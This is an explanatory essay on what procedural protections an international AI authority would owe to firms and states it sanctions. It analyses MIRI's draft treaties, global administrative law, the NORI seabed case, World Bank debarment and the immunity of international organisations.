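# Due process for firms and states sanctioned by an international AI authority

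## What due process is and what an AI authority could order

Due process is the set of procedural protections a public body owes to anyone from whom it takes something away. For instance, before a licensing board strikes off a doctor, it normally has to tell the doctor what the complaint is, hear the answer and explain its decision, which the doctor can then ask a court to review. European lawyers use the phrase "rights of the defence" for much of this, meaning the rights to know the case, see the evidence and answer before the decision is made. Yeazell (1986), in *Fair Hearing*, found that the many forms of these protections in American institutions share the idea that people whom a decision is about to harm have a right to know why and to respond.

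The same problem would arise for a body that polices AI across borders. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission raised the possibility of an international oversight body for the most advanced models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Several published proposals go further and describe an international AI authority that could, under an agreement between states, restrict AI models, the training runs that produce them (weeks or months of computation on thousands of specialised chips) or the data centres that house the chips.

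No international AI authority with the power to sanction firms or states exists. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). On 9 November, a group of governments and AI companies had signed the Paris Call, a declaration that creates no international enforcer and leaves oversight to national authorities. The United States and China had not signed, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

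### The possible orders

For the purposes of due process, a sanction is any measure by the authority that takes away something a firm or state could otherwise do or have. This covers preventive measures as well as punishments, because a firm that loses its data centre suffers the same loss in either case. The target is the firm or state the measure is aimed at. The likely orders differ in whom they affect and in how much the authority can undo if it later finds that it made a mistake.

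| Order | Who bears it | What lifting the order restores | What it cannot restore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | The developer | The run, from its last saved copy | Lost days, the cost of idle chips, a lead over rivals |
| Bar a released model | The developer, and customers who built on the model | Access to the model | Customers who have moved to a competitor |
| Close a facility | The owner, and every firm that rents capacity there | Use of the building and its power supply | Staff and contracts that have gone elsewhere |
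| Remove chips | The owner of the chips | The chips, if the authority kept them in storage | The value they lost as newer chips arrived, or all of it if the authority destroyed them |
| List a state as noncompliant | The state, and indirectly its firms | The state's formal standing | Investment and trust that drained away in the meantime |

A pause is the mildest of these. The text of the Paris Call, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits developers to build fail-safe mechanisms that can restrict, pause or shut down the operations they control, including during training. To order a pause, an authority would also need the legal right to make a firm use these mechanisms and a way to check that it had.

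Barring a model is harder to classify because the effect depends on how the developer released it. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the bar takes effect as soon as the developer cuts off access. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), copies exist on machines all over the world, and an order can stop further distribution but cannot recall existing copies. The authority therefore has a reason to act before release, when it is likely to have less evidence about what the model can do. This pressure to act early on incomplete facts is a large part of why due process is difficult in this field.

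Some politicians want comparable powers for national governments. At a UN summit in Barbados on 23 November, the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles before they can enter a market. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports both remarks. The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that accountability must reach the companies that build AI systems, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). An authority might therefore deal with companies as well as states, even if it had to rely on states to carry out its orders.

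Suppose that states have agreed on a limit on the computation that any one training run may use. Monitoring of electricity use and chip deliveries suggests that a firm in State A is training a model above the limit. The authority can order a pause, which costs the firm 2 million dollars a day. It can bar the finished model, or it can report State A to the other parties for failing to enforce the agreement.

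The monitors may be right, but they may also have mistaken two permitted runs in the same building for one large one, or mistaken serving customers for training. The firm's computer logs would probably show which, but the authority does not have them. If the authority orders a pause and takes 30 days to discover that the firm did nothing wrong, it has imposed a wrongful sanction that cost the firm $60 million. If it does not order a pause and the run was above the limit, the result is a missed violation, and the people the limit protects bear the risk.

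### The elements of due process

In 1975 an American appeals judge, Henry Friendly, drew up a model list of protections for people facing a decision by a government agency. According to Ballotpedia, the list includes an unbiased tribunal, notice of the proposed action and its grounds, a chance to argue against it, the right to call witnesses and cross-examine opposing ones, knowledge of the opposing evidence, a lawyer, and a decision based only on the evidence presented. Five elements cover most of this list and add a chance to have the decision reviewed.

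Notice means that the authority tells the target what it proposes to do and on what grounds, in enough detail for the target to respond usefully. A letter telling the firm in State A only that it has "exceeded the limit" would not be enough, because the firm needs to know which facility and dates the monitors mean, how much computation they think it used, and which clause of the agreement applies.

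A hearing is the chance to answer, in writing or in person, before someone who can still change the outcome. It can take place before the sanction takes effect (a prior hearing) or only afterwards (a later hearing). Either way, its value depends on how much of the case the target can see. The authority's estimate might rest on satellite images or an informant that the government supplying them would refuse to disclose. Evidence that the decision-maker relies on without showing it to the target is called closed evidence. A firm that cannot see it may not know which of its own logs would refute it.

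Reasons are the authority's explanation of why it decided as it did, including why it rejected the target's main arguments. If the firm's logs show two separate runs, the authority has to say why it does not believe the logs, or why the agreement treats the two runs as one. Without that explanation, a reviewer has little basis for judging the decision.

An impartial decision comes from people who have no stake in the result and have not already made up their minds. A familiar danger is that the official who built the case also judges it. An international authority would face another danger, because the states with the most experts to lend it are likely to be those with AI companies of their own. The engineer who assesses the firm in State A may therefore come from a country whose leading company would gain from the pause.

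Review means somebody other than the original decision-maker examines the decision and can annul it or send it back. Its value depends on how closely the reviewer examines the facts and whether the pause continues during the review. If the pause costs a firm 2 million dollars a day, winning after six months helps the firm little unless someone also compensates it for the loss.

Due process requires some of these elements only in certain cases. *Procedural Due Process*, a commentary on the US Constitution, describes notice and a hearing before an impartial tribunal as the core, and cross-examination and access to the other side's documents as dependent on the nature of the case. A ten-day pause should not require the same procedure as the destruction of a billion dollars' worth of chips.

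Due process is separate from the fairness of the rule itself, though people often confuse the two. The limit on computation may be too low, or may favour countries whose companies trained their largest models before it came into force. Even a perfect hearing would not fix this, because its purpose is to establish whether the firm broke the existing rule. An authority can also enforce a sensible limit through an unfair procedure. Proportionality is a further issue, and concerns how severe the penalty is. If the authority permanently shut a firm's only data centre over a training run that was one percent too large, the objection would be to the penalty, however carefully the authority had listened beforehand.

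Due process also differs from transparency toward the public. The authority could show the firm the entire file on its case in confidence and publish nothing. The firm might prefer this, because its logs contain trade secrets and news of an accusation could scare off customers. The authority could also publish a long report without asking for the firm's side. Such a report would help journalists, researchers and other governments, but it would give the firm no chance to answer.

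### Three reasons for owing it

The most practical reason for due process is accuracy. *Procedural Due Process* describes the purpose of procedure as protection from mistaken or unjustified deprivation, not from deprivation itself. A firm that broke the limit has no claim to continue its run. But the authority cannot tell this firm from an innocent one until it has tested its evidence, and in the running example the firm holds the best evidence. Guilty firms also answer notices, and some will send false logs, so a hearing improves accuracy only if the authority can check what it hears. A hearing can even do harm if the warning gives a violator time to move the work elsewhere. Someone who cares about accuracy alone should want more procedure only as long as it reduces wrongful sanctions and missed violations taken together.

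Respect for the person affected is also a reason to grant a hearing, even if the hearing changes nothing. Imposing a serious loss on people without telling them why or letting them speak treats them as objects to be managed. This argument is strong for an engineer whom the authority bans from working on AI. It seems weaker for a corporation, which has no dignity to injure, although its employees and owners do. For a state, the argument has to rest on respect for the population that the government represents. Whether firms and states have procedural rights at all is a separate legal question.

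The third argument for due process is that it controls power. Suppose the authority's director orders the pause because a powerful member state wants its own company to catch up. The pretext is harder to sustain if the director has to give written grounds and an independent reviewer can check them against the file. This benefits the firm and every state that joined on the understanding that the authority would enforce only a limit on computation. The argument does not depend on the target being innocent or having feelings, so it is the strongest of the three for an institution whose targets would mostly be companies and governments.

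The reasons for due process can call for different procedures in the same case. If only accuracy mattered, a security-cleared expert could study the closed evidence on the firm's behalf without the firm ever learning what it contained. Respect would require telling the firm at least the gist. Anyone worried about the abuse of power would want to know who appointed the expert.

### Global administrative law

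Due process rules developed around national agencies, which answer to courts and parliaments. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argued in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* that bodies governing across borders owe similar procedural duties. They use the term "global administrative law" for the principles and practices that hold such bodies to account, above all through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review.

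Kingsbury and colleagues begin by observing that much of the work of international bodies is administration, rather than treaty-making or settling disputes between states. These bodies make detailed rules and apply them to particular cases. Examples include the sanctions committees of the UN Security Council, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the supervision of the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses states' controls on money laundering. Their decisions often affect individuals and firms, even when a national government formally carries them out. The traditional view is that international bodies are accountable because they answer to states, which answer to their own voters and courts. Kingsbury and colleagues thought this was no longer sufficient, because some of these bodies have too much discretion to count as simply agents of their members,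 and because national law reaches only the national part of the process. In the running example, a judge in State A could examine the government's order to the firm, but the authority would have made the finding that the run was too large, and State A would have promised to act on it.

Kingsbury and colleagues supported the claim with examples, though these showed that protections were uneven. In the *Shrimp/Turtle* case of 1998, the appeal body of the World Trade Organization faulted the United States for restricting shrimp imports without giving the exporting countries a formal opportunity to be heard. The Financial Action Task Force let even non-members comment before it placed them on a list of noncompliant states. Athletes accused of doping had a chance to be heard, a written decision with reasons, and an appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The Security Council, by contrast,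 gave people no way to take part before it adopted economic sanctions that would affect them. Those whose assets it froze under its anti-terrorism resolutions had only a limited opportunity to challenge the decision afterwards, and no independent body scrutinised its sanctions decisions. In 2005, an athlete accused of doping therefore had better procedural protection than someone on a UN terrorism list. This is a discouraging precedent for an AI authority, whose work would be closely related to national security.

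Global administrative law's status as law is also open to question. Kingsbury and colleagues called the field embryonic and conceded that many international lawyers still regarded administration as the business of states. Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, traced the label to academic initiatives of the early 2000s. A firm could not rely on the field to demand a hearing before a world court. For a future AI authority, it mainly offers design arguments and examples, which the states writing the founding agreement would be free to ignore. In their 2005 article, Kingsbury and colleagues also raised the political objection that describing global governance as administration may make it look legitimate, in ways that favour the powers already in charge and Western ideas of good procedure. They replied that the same description gives weaker states something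 definite to complain about.

The article's most useful point for AI is that some justifications for due process require less agreement between governments than others. It distinguishes three purposes: keeping the parts of a regime within their assigned roles, protecting the rights of persons or states, and promoting democracy. Its example is arms control, where states share few values and cooperate only where their interests meet. That leaves little common ground for an argument from individual rights, and the article found no convincing theory of global democracy to build on. Keeping the institution to its mandate requires much less agreement, and procedural rights for states can persuade them to join by limiting collective action. Governments that will never agree on what a state owes a private company may still want assurance that rivals cannot use the authority against them.

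National administrative law commonly relaxes its standards when security is at stake. Kingsbury and colleagues left open how far global bodies should copy that exception. An AI authority could invoke it in almost every case, since governments would limit large training runs because they consider them dangerous.

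## What published draft AI agreements offer a sanctioned party

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns of human extinction from AI, has published two drafts of an agreement that would create an international AI authority. One is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Neither has legal force, but both are detailed enough to check, clause by clause, what a sanctioned party could do if the authority made a mistake.

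Both drafts are meant to prevent superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. They ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and require the authority's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone may carry out smaller runs. The ban would cover ordinary commercial work. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3, a model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

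### Permission and pause orders

Under the website draft, a state must report a run in the middle band before it starts, hand over all the training code and give the authority's staff supervised access to the data. If the authority does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead. This gives applicants only weak protection against being refused through silence, because the authority can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. A state may appeal against "excessive delays" to the Director-General, who runs the authority's staff, or to the Executive Council of member states. The draft contains no other right of appeal, so a state cannot appeal against a refusal.

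The November draft drops both the 30-day rule and the appeal. A run in the middle band needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are present at the facility, and either can withhold approval or demand changes. Suppose the firm in State A wants to train a translation model that would compete with an American product, and the American inspector does not sign. The inspector does not have to explain the refusal, so the firm cannot tell whether the objection is technical or commercial.

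In both drafts, the authority can pause an approved run after it has begun if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". It can also pause a whole class of runs, so a firm's run could be paused because of what a competitor's model did. The pause lasts until the authority considers the runs safe. The clause does not define "worrisome", require notice or reasons, or set a deadline for reviewing the pause. There is a good case for stopping a dangerous run before hearing anyone, but it is harder to see why the firm should not get a hearing the following week, when the run is already paused and a hearing would add no danger.

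If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can also immediately change the computation limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. The article does not exempt runs already under way, so a firm could be in violation for continuing a run that complied when it began. Even so, the automatic expiry, which the pause order lacks, is one of the better protections in either draft.

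Article VII, on monitoring how owners use their chips, requires an owner to switch off chips if the authority decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about what those chips are doing. The authority does not need to suspect wrongdoing, so a firm could lose the use of a data centre because the authority's methods were not good enough. The article provides no way to argue that a less drastic check would work.

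### How a state defends itself

Disputes fall under Article XI, which is nearly identical in the two drafts. Any state that suspects another of a violation, or finds a situation ambiguous, notifies that state, the Director-General and the council. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the notification and 5 days to clarify the situation. If this does not resolve the matter, the complaining state can ask the council to help adjudicate, and can request an inspection.

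In the running example, State A would have 5 days to obtain the firm's logs, find engineers who can interpret them and show that the monitors had mistaken two permitted runs for one. A well-organised government could probably manage this if the notification named the facility and the dates. But Article XI does not specify what a notification must contain, so State A might spend most of the 5 days finding out what the accusation was.

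MIRI took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention but deliberately shortened the period from 10 days to 5, and its commentary says that even 5 may be too long. Scher and colleagues set deadlines in hours and days because they hoped states would wait for a ruling before acting alone. That depends mainly on how quickly the council rules, but the article sets deadlines only for the accused state. State A could answer on time and then wait months for a decision while its rivals considered whether to act alone.

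Once the council has the case, it can commission documents from the authority's staff and hold closed technical sessions. It must also provide "appropriate information" it holds about the concern, but the article does not specify who should receive it or what counts as appropriate. The accused state has no explicit right to attend the sessions, read the documents or reply to them. Some evidence would have to stay confidential because both drafts protect the identity of whistleblowers and allow disclosure only when strictly necessary. That protection is sensible when an engineer has reported a secret data centre to a foreign body, but neither draft guarantees the accused a substitute, such as a summary of the evidence or an independent person to test it on the accused's behalf.

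The website draft's article on training adds a more definite disclosure duty. If the authority determines that a declared training run violates the treaty, it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. The accused state is a party, so it would see at least part of the case. The duty covers only runs the state had declared, and the November version removes it. Under that version, the authority sends everything it holds to the United States and China.

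If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions". These actions, which individual states take against AI development elsewhere, range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes on data centres.

### Who sits in judgment

In the website draft, the council has 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council hold seats automatically, and all the parties elect the other ten for two-year terms, with one vote each. Most decisions, including findings of violation, need a simple majority. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to take away a state's chips if the majority is counted only among those present. No clause requires a member to stand aside when it brought the complaint or when its own companies would gain.

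The council also approves "challenge inspections", short-notice visits to suspected sites, and appoints the Director-General, whose staff collect the evidence. It may therefore rule on a violation after having voted that the suspicion was serious enough to investigate. The accused state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the inspection team. A conference of all the parties considers compliance matters that the council reports, but the draft does not explicitly empower the conference to overturn a finding.

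In the November draft, the council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others later. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body that runs the system day to day. The council therefore cannot find either country in violation unless that country agrees. The United States could also veto an order pausing an American company's run, and China could do the same for a Chinese company, which would protect the company better than any hearing.

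A firm in State A has no such protector. The council may invite other states into its discussions, but State A has no right to an invitation, even when it is accused. The two members can also amend the agreement on their own, so they could remove a right of appeal that State A had negotiated as a condition of joining. The website draft, by contrast, requires every party to consent to an amendment, or at least not to object.

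Scher and colleagues defend this structure on the grounds that it reflects who holds power in AI and keeps the agreement flexible. They are probably right that neither superpower would submit to a body that could outvote it. That explains why the two need a veto over decisions against themselves, but not why everyone else should go without a hearing.

### The presumption about purpose

Article II of both drafts requires the parties to assume that AI development is aimed at superintelligence if it breaks the training limits without the authority's permission. This could be the most dangerous sentence for a target, because Article XII allows any state to take Protective Actions on credible evidence that someone is conducting activities "aimed at" superintelligence in violation of the agreement. The accuser therefore needs evidence only about the size of the run.

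The firm could still argue that its run was below the limit, which is the dispute in the running example. Under the draft's wording, it could not admit exceeding the limit and defend itself by proving that the run had a harmless purpose. A company that trained a medical model slightly above 10²⁴ operations would be in the same position as one trying to build a superintelligence. The authority can grant exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, but the developer would need one in advance.

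Scher and colleagues at MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they use computation as a proxy and ignore the developer's purpose. That reasoning supports a strict limit, but it gives much less support for treating every breach as an attempt to build the most dangerous technology imaginable, since an apparent breach may be a measurement error.

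Protective Actions have to be necessary and proportionate, and a state should try sanctions and diplomacy first unless the situation is urgent. When it acts, or as soon as security permits, the state also has to publish a statement that explains its purpose, identifies the activities and assets it is targeting and sets out what would make it stop. The statement need not include the evidence. This is still the clearest duty to give reasons in either draft, and it would apply to a state that bombs a data centre but not to an authority that pauses a training run.

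The council reviews each Protective Action afterwards, when the hardware may already be gone. It may also be reviewing an action that it recommended. The November draft's consensus rule would also let the United States or China block a finding against its own strike. Withdrawing from the agreement would not protect a state that feared a strike, because the state would remain subject to Protective Actions afterwards. Withdrawal also takes 12 months, during which the state has to remove its large chip clusters or make them permanently inoperable.

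### What is missing

Neither draft creates an independent tribunal. In its commentary on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies site, MIRI mentions that the Chemical Weapons Convention encourages states to take suitable cases to the International Court of Justice, but Article XI does not include that step.

Firms have almost no standing. Only states can raise a concern, answer one or appeal against delay, even though most of the chips and models would belong to companies. The one exception is that researchers and organisations can ask the authority where the boundary of banned research lies. If State A decided that defending its firm was not worth a quarrel with the United States, the firm would have nobody to represent it.

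No article requires the authority to give reasons for refusing or pausing a run, or the council to give reasons for finding a violation. The articles also provide no compensation for a wrongful sanction. Scher and colleagues come closest, remarking that the US government could use its constitutional power to take private property for public purposes, with payment, when it moved chips into monitored facilities. That payment would come under American law and would not help a firm in State A whose run the authority had paused by mistake.

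Neither text should be judged as a finished treaty. On the website, MIRI says its drafters are not policymakers and "not well-versed in international law". It calls the text an illustration and the numbers guesses, and it expects experts and negotiators to rework everything, probably into several treaties. Scher and colleagues add that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. MIRI marked many of the places where an annex would later have to supply detail, such as the definition of an AI chip and the approved ways to destroy one, but none of those notes concerns a hearing or an appeal. The drafters seem to have concentrated on catching violators and given little thought to what happens when the authority accuses the wrong party.

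### Other proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues for an International AI Organisation that would certify states rather than companies. A state would earn a certificate by meeting international standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Losing the certificate would thus hurt every AI exporter in the country, including firms that had followed the rules. A fair procedure would have to consider these firms as well as the government whose regulation fell short.

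Scholefield and colleagues also describe a disagreement over who should bear the burden of proof. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argued in 2023 that developers should provide affirmative evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries, though they accepted that nobody could yet fully explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Luca Righetti assumed in 2024 that policymakers would have to show that a model was dangerous, and wanted tests convincing enough to justify a pause. The choice matters to a sanctioned developer because, if it bears the burden and the evidence is inconclusive, it loses even when its model is safe.

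The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend does not clearly assign the burden of proof. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would audit every model above a computation threshold. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But states have to pause development only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which shifts the burden to the institutes. If the tests are inconclusive, it is therefore unclear whether development must pause.

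Such cases could be common. The same paper reports that small changes in a test's wording can significantly alter a model's results, and that the UK's institute does not think its evaluations can certify a system as safe. A developer facing a pause would therefore have plenty to contest. The institutes may ask for a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks are acceptable, which would at least record the developer's side before the decision. But the recommendations do not mention an appeal, and the institutes would set the threshold, run the key tests and judge the results. The developer's best hope might be a national court, since each state would carry out the pause on its own territory.

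The main institutional development of 2026 is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in Shanghai. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July, and Fudan University (2026) reports that at least seven more states signed on 31 July. The ministry's short summary covers cooperation, governance and safe development, but mentions neither a power to impose sanctions nor a procedure for disputes. It is too brief to be a good guide to what the agreement contains.

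In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang argues for a stronger version of the organisation, with authority to monitor compliance and make binding decisions. Huang says it would provide mechanisms for resolving disputes but does not describe them. Huang also proposes an advisory council in which technology developers, affected communities and governments would have an equal voice. The council would let companies comment on the organisation's general policies, but a company whose model had been banned would need the right to see the case against it and to answer before someone who could lift the ban.

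## Who can claim due process

A procedural right is of little use to someone without standing, which is the right to bring a particular claim before a particular court or body. A loss alone is usually not enough to give a claimant standing. When an authority pauses a training run, the developer loses time, the owner of the data centre may lose rent, and customers and investors may lose money. The court or body has to decide whose right the pause infringed, and everyone else depends on that party to bring a claim.

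International bodies make this harder because they usually work in two steps. A treaty body binds the states that joined it, and each state then uses its own law to bind the firms on its territory. In the running example, the firm would lose 2 million dollars a day because of a finding from a procedure it was not a party to.

State A could speak for the firm, but their interests may conflict. If the run was too large, State A's best defence might be that the firm deceived its inspectors. Even if the run was legal, State A might accept a month's pause in exchange for a concession on something it cares about more.

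### Companies and states as holders of rights

The argument from accuracy applies fully to companies, because the firm has the logs and the engineers who can explain them. State A knows what its inspectors checked and what permits it issued. An authority that heard only one of them would miss much of the evidence.

A company has a much weaker claim to due process on grounds of dignity than a person does, but legal systems commonly protect companies anyway. American courts apply the constitutional guarantee of due process to corporations, and the European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of companies as well as people. In its *Barcelona Traction* judgment, the International Court of Justice (1970) described the company as an institution that states create under their own law, with rights and obligations of its own. If companies have these rights because the rights are useful,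 the states drafting an AI agreement have some freedom to shape them. For example, the states could let a firm see and answer the evidence without letting it delay an urgent order.

A state's claim to due process rests mainly on the bargain it made. It accepted limits on its own conduct in return for a promise that the authority would enforce those limits as written, and a hearing is one way to hold the other parties to that promise. Hearings matter most to weaker states because they may have no other way to contest a finding, whereas a powerful government can threaten to leave or retaliate.

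### A claim by the home state

The traditional remedy for a company wronged abroad is diplomatic protection, in which its home state takes up the complaint against the state responsible. *Barcelona Traction* shows how little control the company has over this process. The Canadian company supplied electricity in Spain through subsidiaries. A Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, and its property there was later sold. Belgium said its nationals held 88 percent of the shares, and complained that for years the Spanish courts had not heard objections from the company or its backers.

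Canada had protested to Spain from 1948 but had stopped by the time Belgium sued, apparently because it thought private negotiations should settle the matter. The court rejected Belgium's claim without deciding whether Spain had acted unlawfully. The shareholders had lost money, but the rights at stake belonged to the company, and only the company's national state could claim for it. The company's national state was Canada, where it was incorporated and had its registered office.

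The International Court of Justice added that a state is the "sole judge" of whether to protect a company, how far to go and when to stop. The state may decide for political reasons unrelated to the case. A company that thinks its government has done too little has no remedy in international law, though national law may give it one. The court denied that this left a legal vacuum because Canada still had the right to claim and had chosen not to use it, which is logically correct but does not help the company.

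AI companies also have subsidiaries and foreign investors. If the firm in the running example is incorporated in State A but investors in State B own most of it, State B has no general right to claim for the firm. State A does, but it would struggle to find a court to hear the claim. The International Court of Justice decides contentious cases only between states, so State A could not sue the authority there.

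The 1970 judgment noted a way around this, since treaties sometimes give companies a direct right to defend their interests through a set procedure. Many investment treaties give companies this right against states, and the law of the sea gives it to them against an international regulator.

### Contractors before the Seabed Disputes Chamber

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company that wants to explore or mine the seabed beyond national waters needs a contract with the International Seabed Authority and the sponsorship of a member state. The company can sue the Authority without its sponsor acting on its behalf. It does so in the Seabed Disputes Chamber, a group of judges within the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. It can sue over the interpretation of its contract, or over acts relating to seabed activities that are directed at it or directly affect its legitimate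 interests.

No company had used this route before June 2026, when Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI) and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML), each filed a case. The NORI order, in the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea's *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026), describes how the Seabed Authority asked all 21 of its contractors whether they were at risk of breaking their obligations. All of them said no. The Authority then picked out two as "requiring specific attention" and sent NORI three questions about possible involvement in seabed mining outside the treaty system. Before answering, NORI asked for the legal basis and further details. The chair of the technical commission running the inquiry replied that she could not take a position until the commission met.

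According to Antsygina's *The Order That Changed More Than It Granted*, both companies belong to The Metals Company of Canada. The suspicion arises because a third subsidiary is applying to the United States, which never joined the convention, for licences that cover much of the same seabed.

The Seabed Authority argued that the case was premature because it had established no facts and imposed no penalty, and had only sent a private letter asking for information. It also relied on a clause that bars the Chamber from reviewing its discretionary powers. On 18 July, 43 days after NORI filed, the judges unanimously ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its procedures and questions well enough for NORI to "respond meaningfully". They accepted that they could not second-guess the Authority's judgment about compliance, but held that due process is a legal duty and so not a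 matter of discretion. They also reasoned that a company that misses its chance to take part in a decision cannot ordinarily get it back, and that money may not make up for the loss.

If an AI authority accepted the same rule, a developer could go to court while inspectors were still asking questions, long before a pause. That would catch mistakes early but also create opportunities for delay, and a dispute as long as NORI's could outlast a training run. NORI's original deadline for answering was 31 May, and in July it was still arguing about the questions. After the Chamber's president told both sides to do nothing that might undermine a future order, the Seabed Authority temporarily stopped considering NORI's application to extend its contract.

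The judges limited that danger by refusing to suspend the inquiry, and the International Seabed Authority's *Statement on the orders delivered by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* confirmed that the inquiry would continue. Two days after the order, the Seabed Authority's council extended NORI's contract by five years, according to PINA, a Pacific news service. A Greenpeace campaigner called the litigation a "distraction tactic". Antsygina thinks the litigation was both a genuine defence of contractors' rights and a well-timed source of leverage, and that seems the fairest reading. The order is provisional, and the Chamber could still change its view of its jurisdiction when it decides the full case.

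NORI's sponsor, the Pacific state of Nauru (Naoero in the court's papers), also took part. The Seabed Authority asked the judges to withdraw Nauru's invitation to speak at this stage. The judges refused, gave Nauru 30 minutes and gave the Seabed Authority an extra 30 minutes. An AI agreement could likewise let the firm present its own evidence while its government defends the national interest. Nauru is not neutral, however, because, as Greenpeace International points out, NORI will pay its government if the American subsidiary mines outside the treaty system.

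The case also shows how a corporate group can complicate enforcement. The law treats NORI and the American subsidiary as separate companies, as it did Barcelona Traction and its shareholders. Judge Kriangsak Kittichaisaree wrote in a declaration that the Chamber might examine at the next stage whether NORI was misusing this separation to evade treaty obligations. An AI company could similarly keep one subsidiary under the authority's rules while another trained a larger model in a country outside the agreement. Even if the compliant subsidiary has standing, the authority should still be able to ask what the rest of the group is doing.

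NORI could sue because it had a contract. Developers could have similar grounds to sue if an AI authority issued permits to them directly. Under the MIRI drafts, however, states report training runs or seek approval for them, so a developer would have no agreement with the authority that it could enforce.

### The World Bank's internal appeal

The World Bank also deals with companies directly, without a court. If it finds that a firm committed fraud or corruption in a project the Bank finances, it can debar the firm, excluding it from future Bank-financed contracts. The Bank can carry out this decision without a government because it controls the money.

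The World Bank's sanctions procedure has two levels. Investigators submit their evidence to a suspension and debarment officer, who decides whether it is sufficient and recommends a sanction. That sanction takes effect unless the firm contests the case before a separate Sanctions Board, which considers it afresh and makes the final decision. The firm can also negotiate a settlement. The procedure keeps simple cases short and gives a firm that disputes the facts a decision by people who did not prepare the case against it.

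Mayer Brown's *The World Bank Group* (2026) reports that complaints rose in the 2025 financial year, which ended in June, while the number of sanctions held steady. The World Bank's *Sanctions System Data Companion* covers every firm and individual the Bank sanctioned that year and gives data on the length of proceedings. An AI authority should publish similar figures, because a right of appeal is of little use to a developer if appeals take longer than the useful life of its model.

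The World Bank debarred Webmasters Kenya, which built the Kenyan government's eCitizen online service, until June 2031 over a proposal for a project in Somalia, and also debarred the company's founder (Ncube, 2026, *World Bank Bars Kenya's eCitizen Builder Over a Somalia Contract*). For a small technology firm, losing access to Bank-financed work for years could do more damage than a fine.

The weakness of this model is that the Bank wrote the procedure and can change it. A treaty would make a developer's rights more secure. But an internal board would be quicker to set up, and the authority could create one even if its members refused to accept an international court.

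### Immunity in national courts

A firm without such a route might try to sue the authority in an ordinary national court. The authority would probably plead immunity, which requires the court to dismiss the case without deciding whether the organisation acted lawfully. The main justification for immunity is that it protects the organisation's independence. If national judges could block the authority's orders, the country hosting its headquarters would have far more influence over it than other members would.

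The European Court of Human Rights somewhat weakened this rule in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two computer programmers who worked at a European Space Agency centre in Germany claimed that they had become its employees. German courts dismissed their case because the agency had immunity. The European court upheld the dismissal after finding that the men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights, partly because the agency had its own appeals board. This gives an organisation a practical reason to create an internal appeal, since its immunity in Europe may be harder to defend without one.

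The same court later declined to make this a strict condition. Relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica wanted to sue the United Nations over its peacekeepers' failure to protect the victims. The court accepted the UN's immunity even though the relatives had no other way to bring a claim against it, and gave weight to the Security Council's responsibility for peace and security. An AI authority would probably describe its own work in similar terms.

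The Haiti cholera litigation had a similar result. Cholera victims sued the UN in New York, alleging that its peacekeepers had brought the disease to Haiti and let sewage contaminate a river. A treaty requires the UN to provide a way to settle private claims, but the UN had refused to consider theirs. The American courts dismissed the case anyway, because they held that the UN was immune whether or not it had met that duty. If the authority's founding agreement promises to settle claims fairly, that promise may therefore be of no use to claimants unless the agreement also names a body that can hear them.

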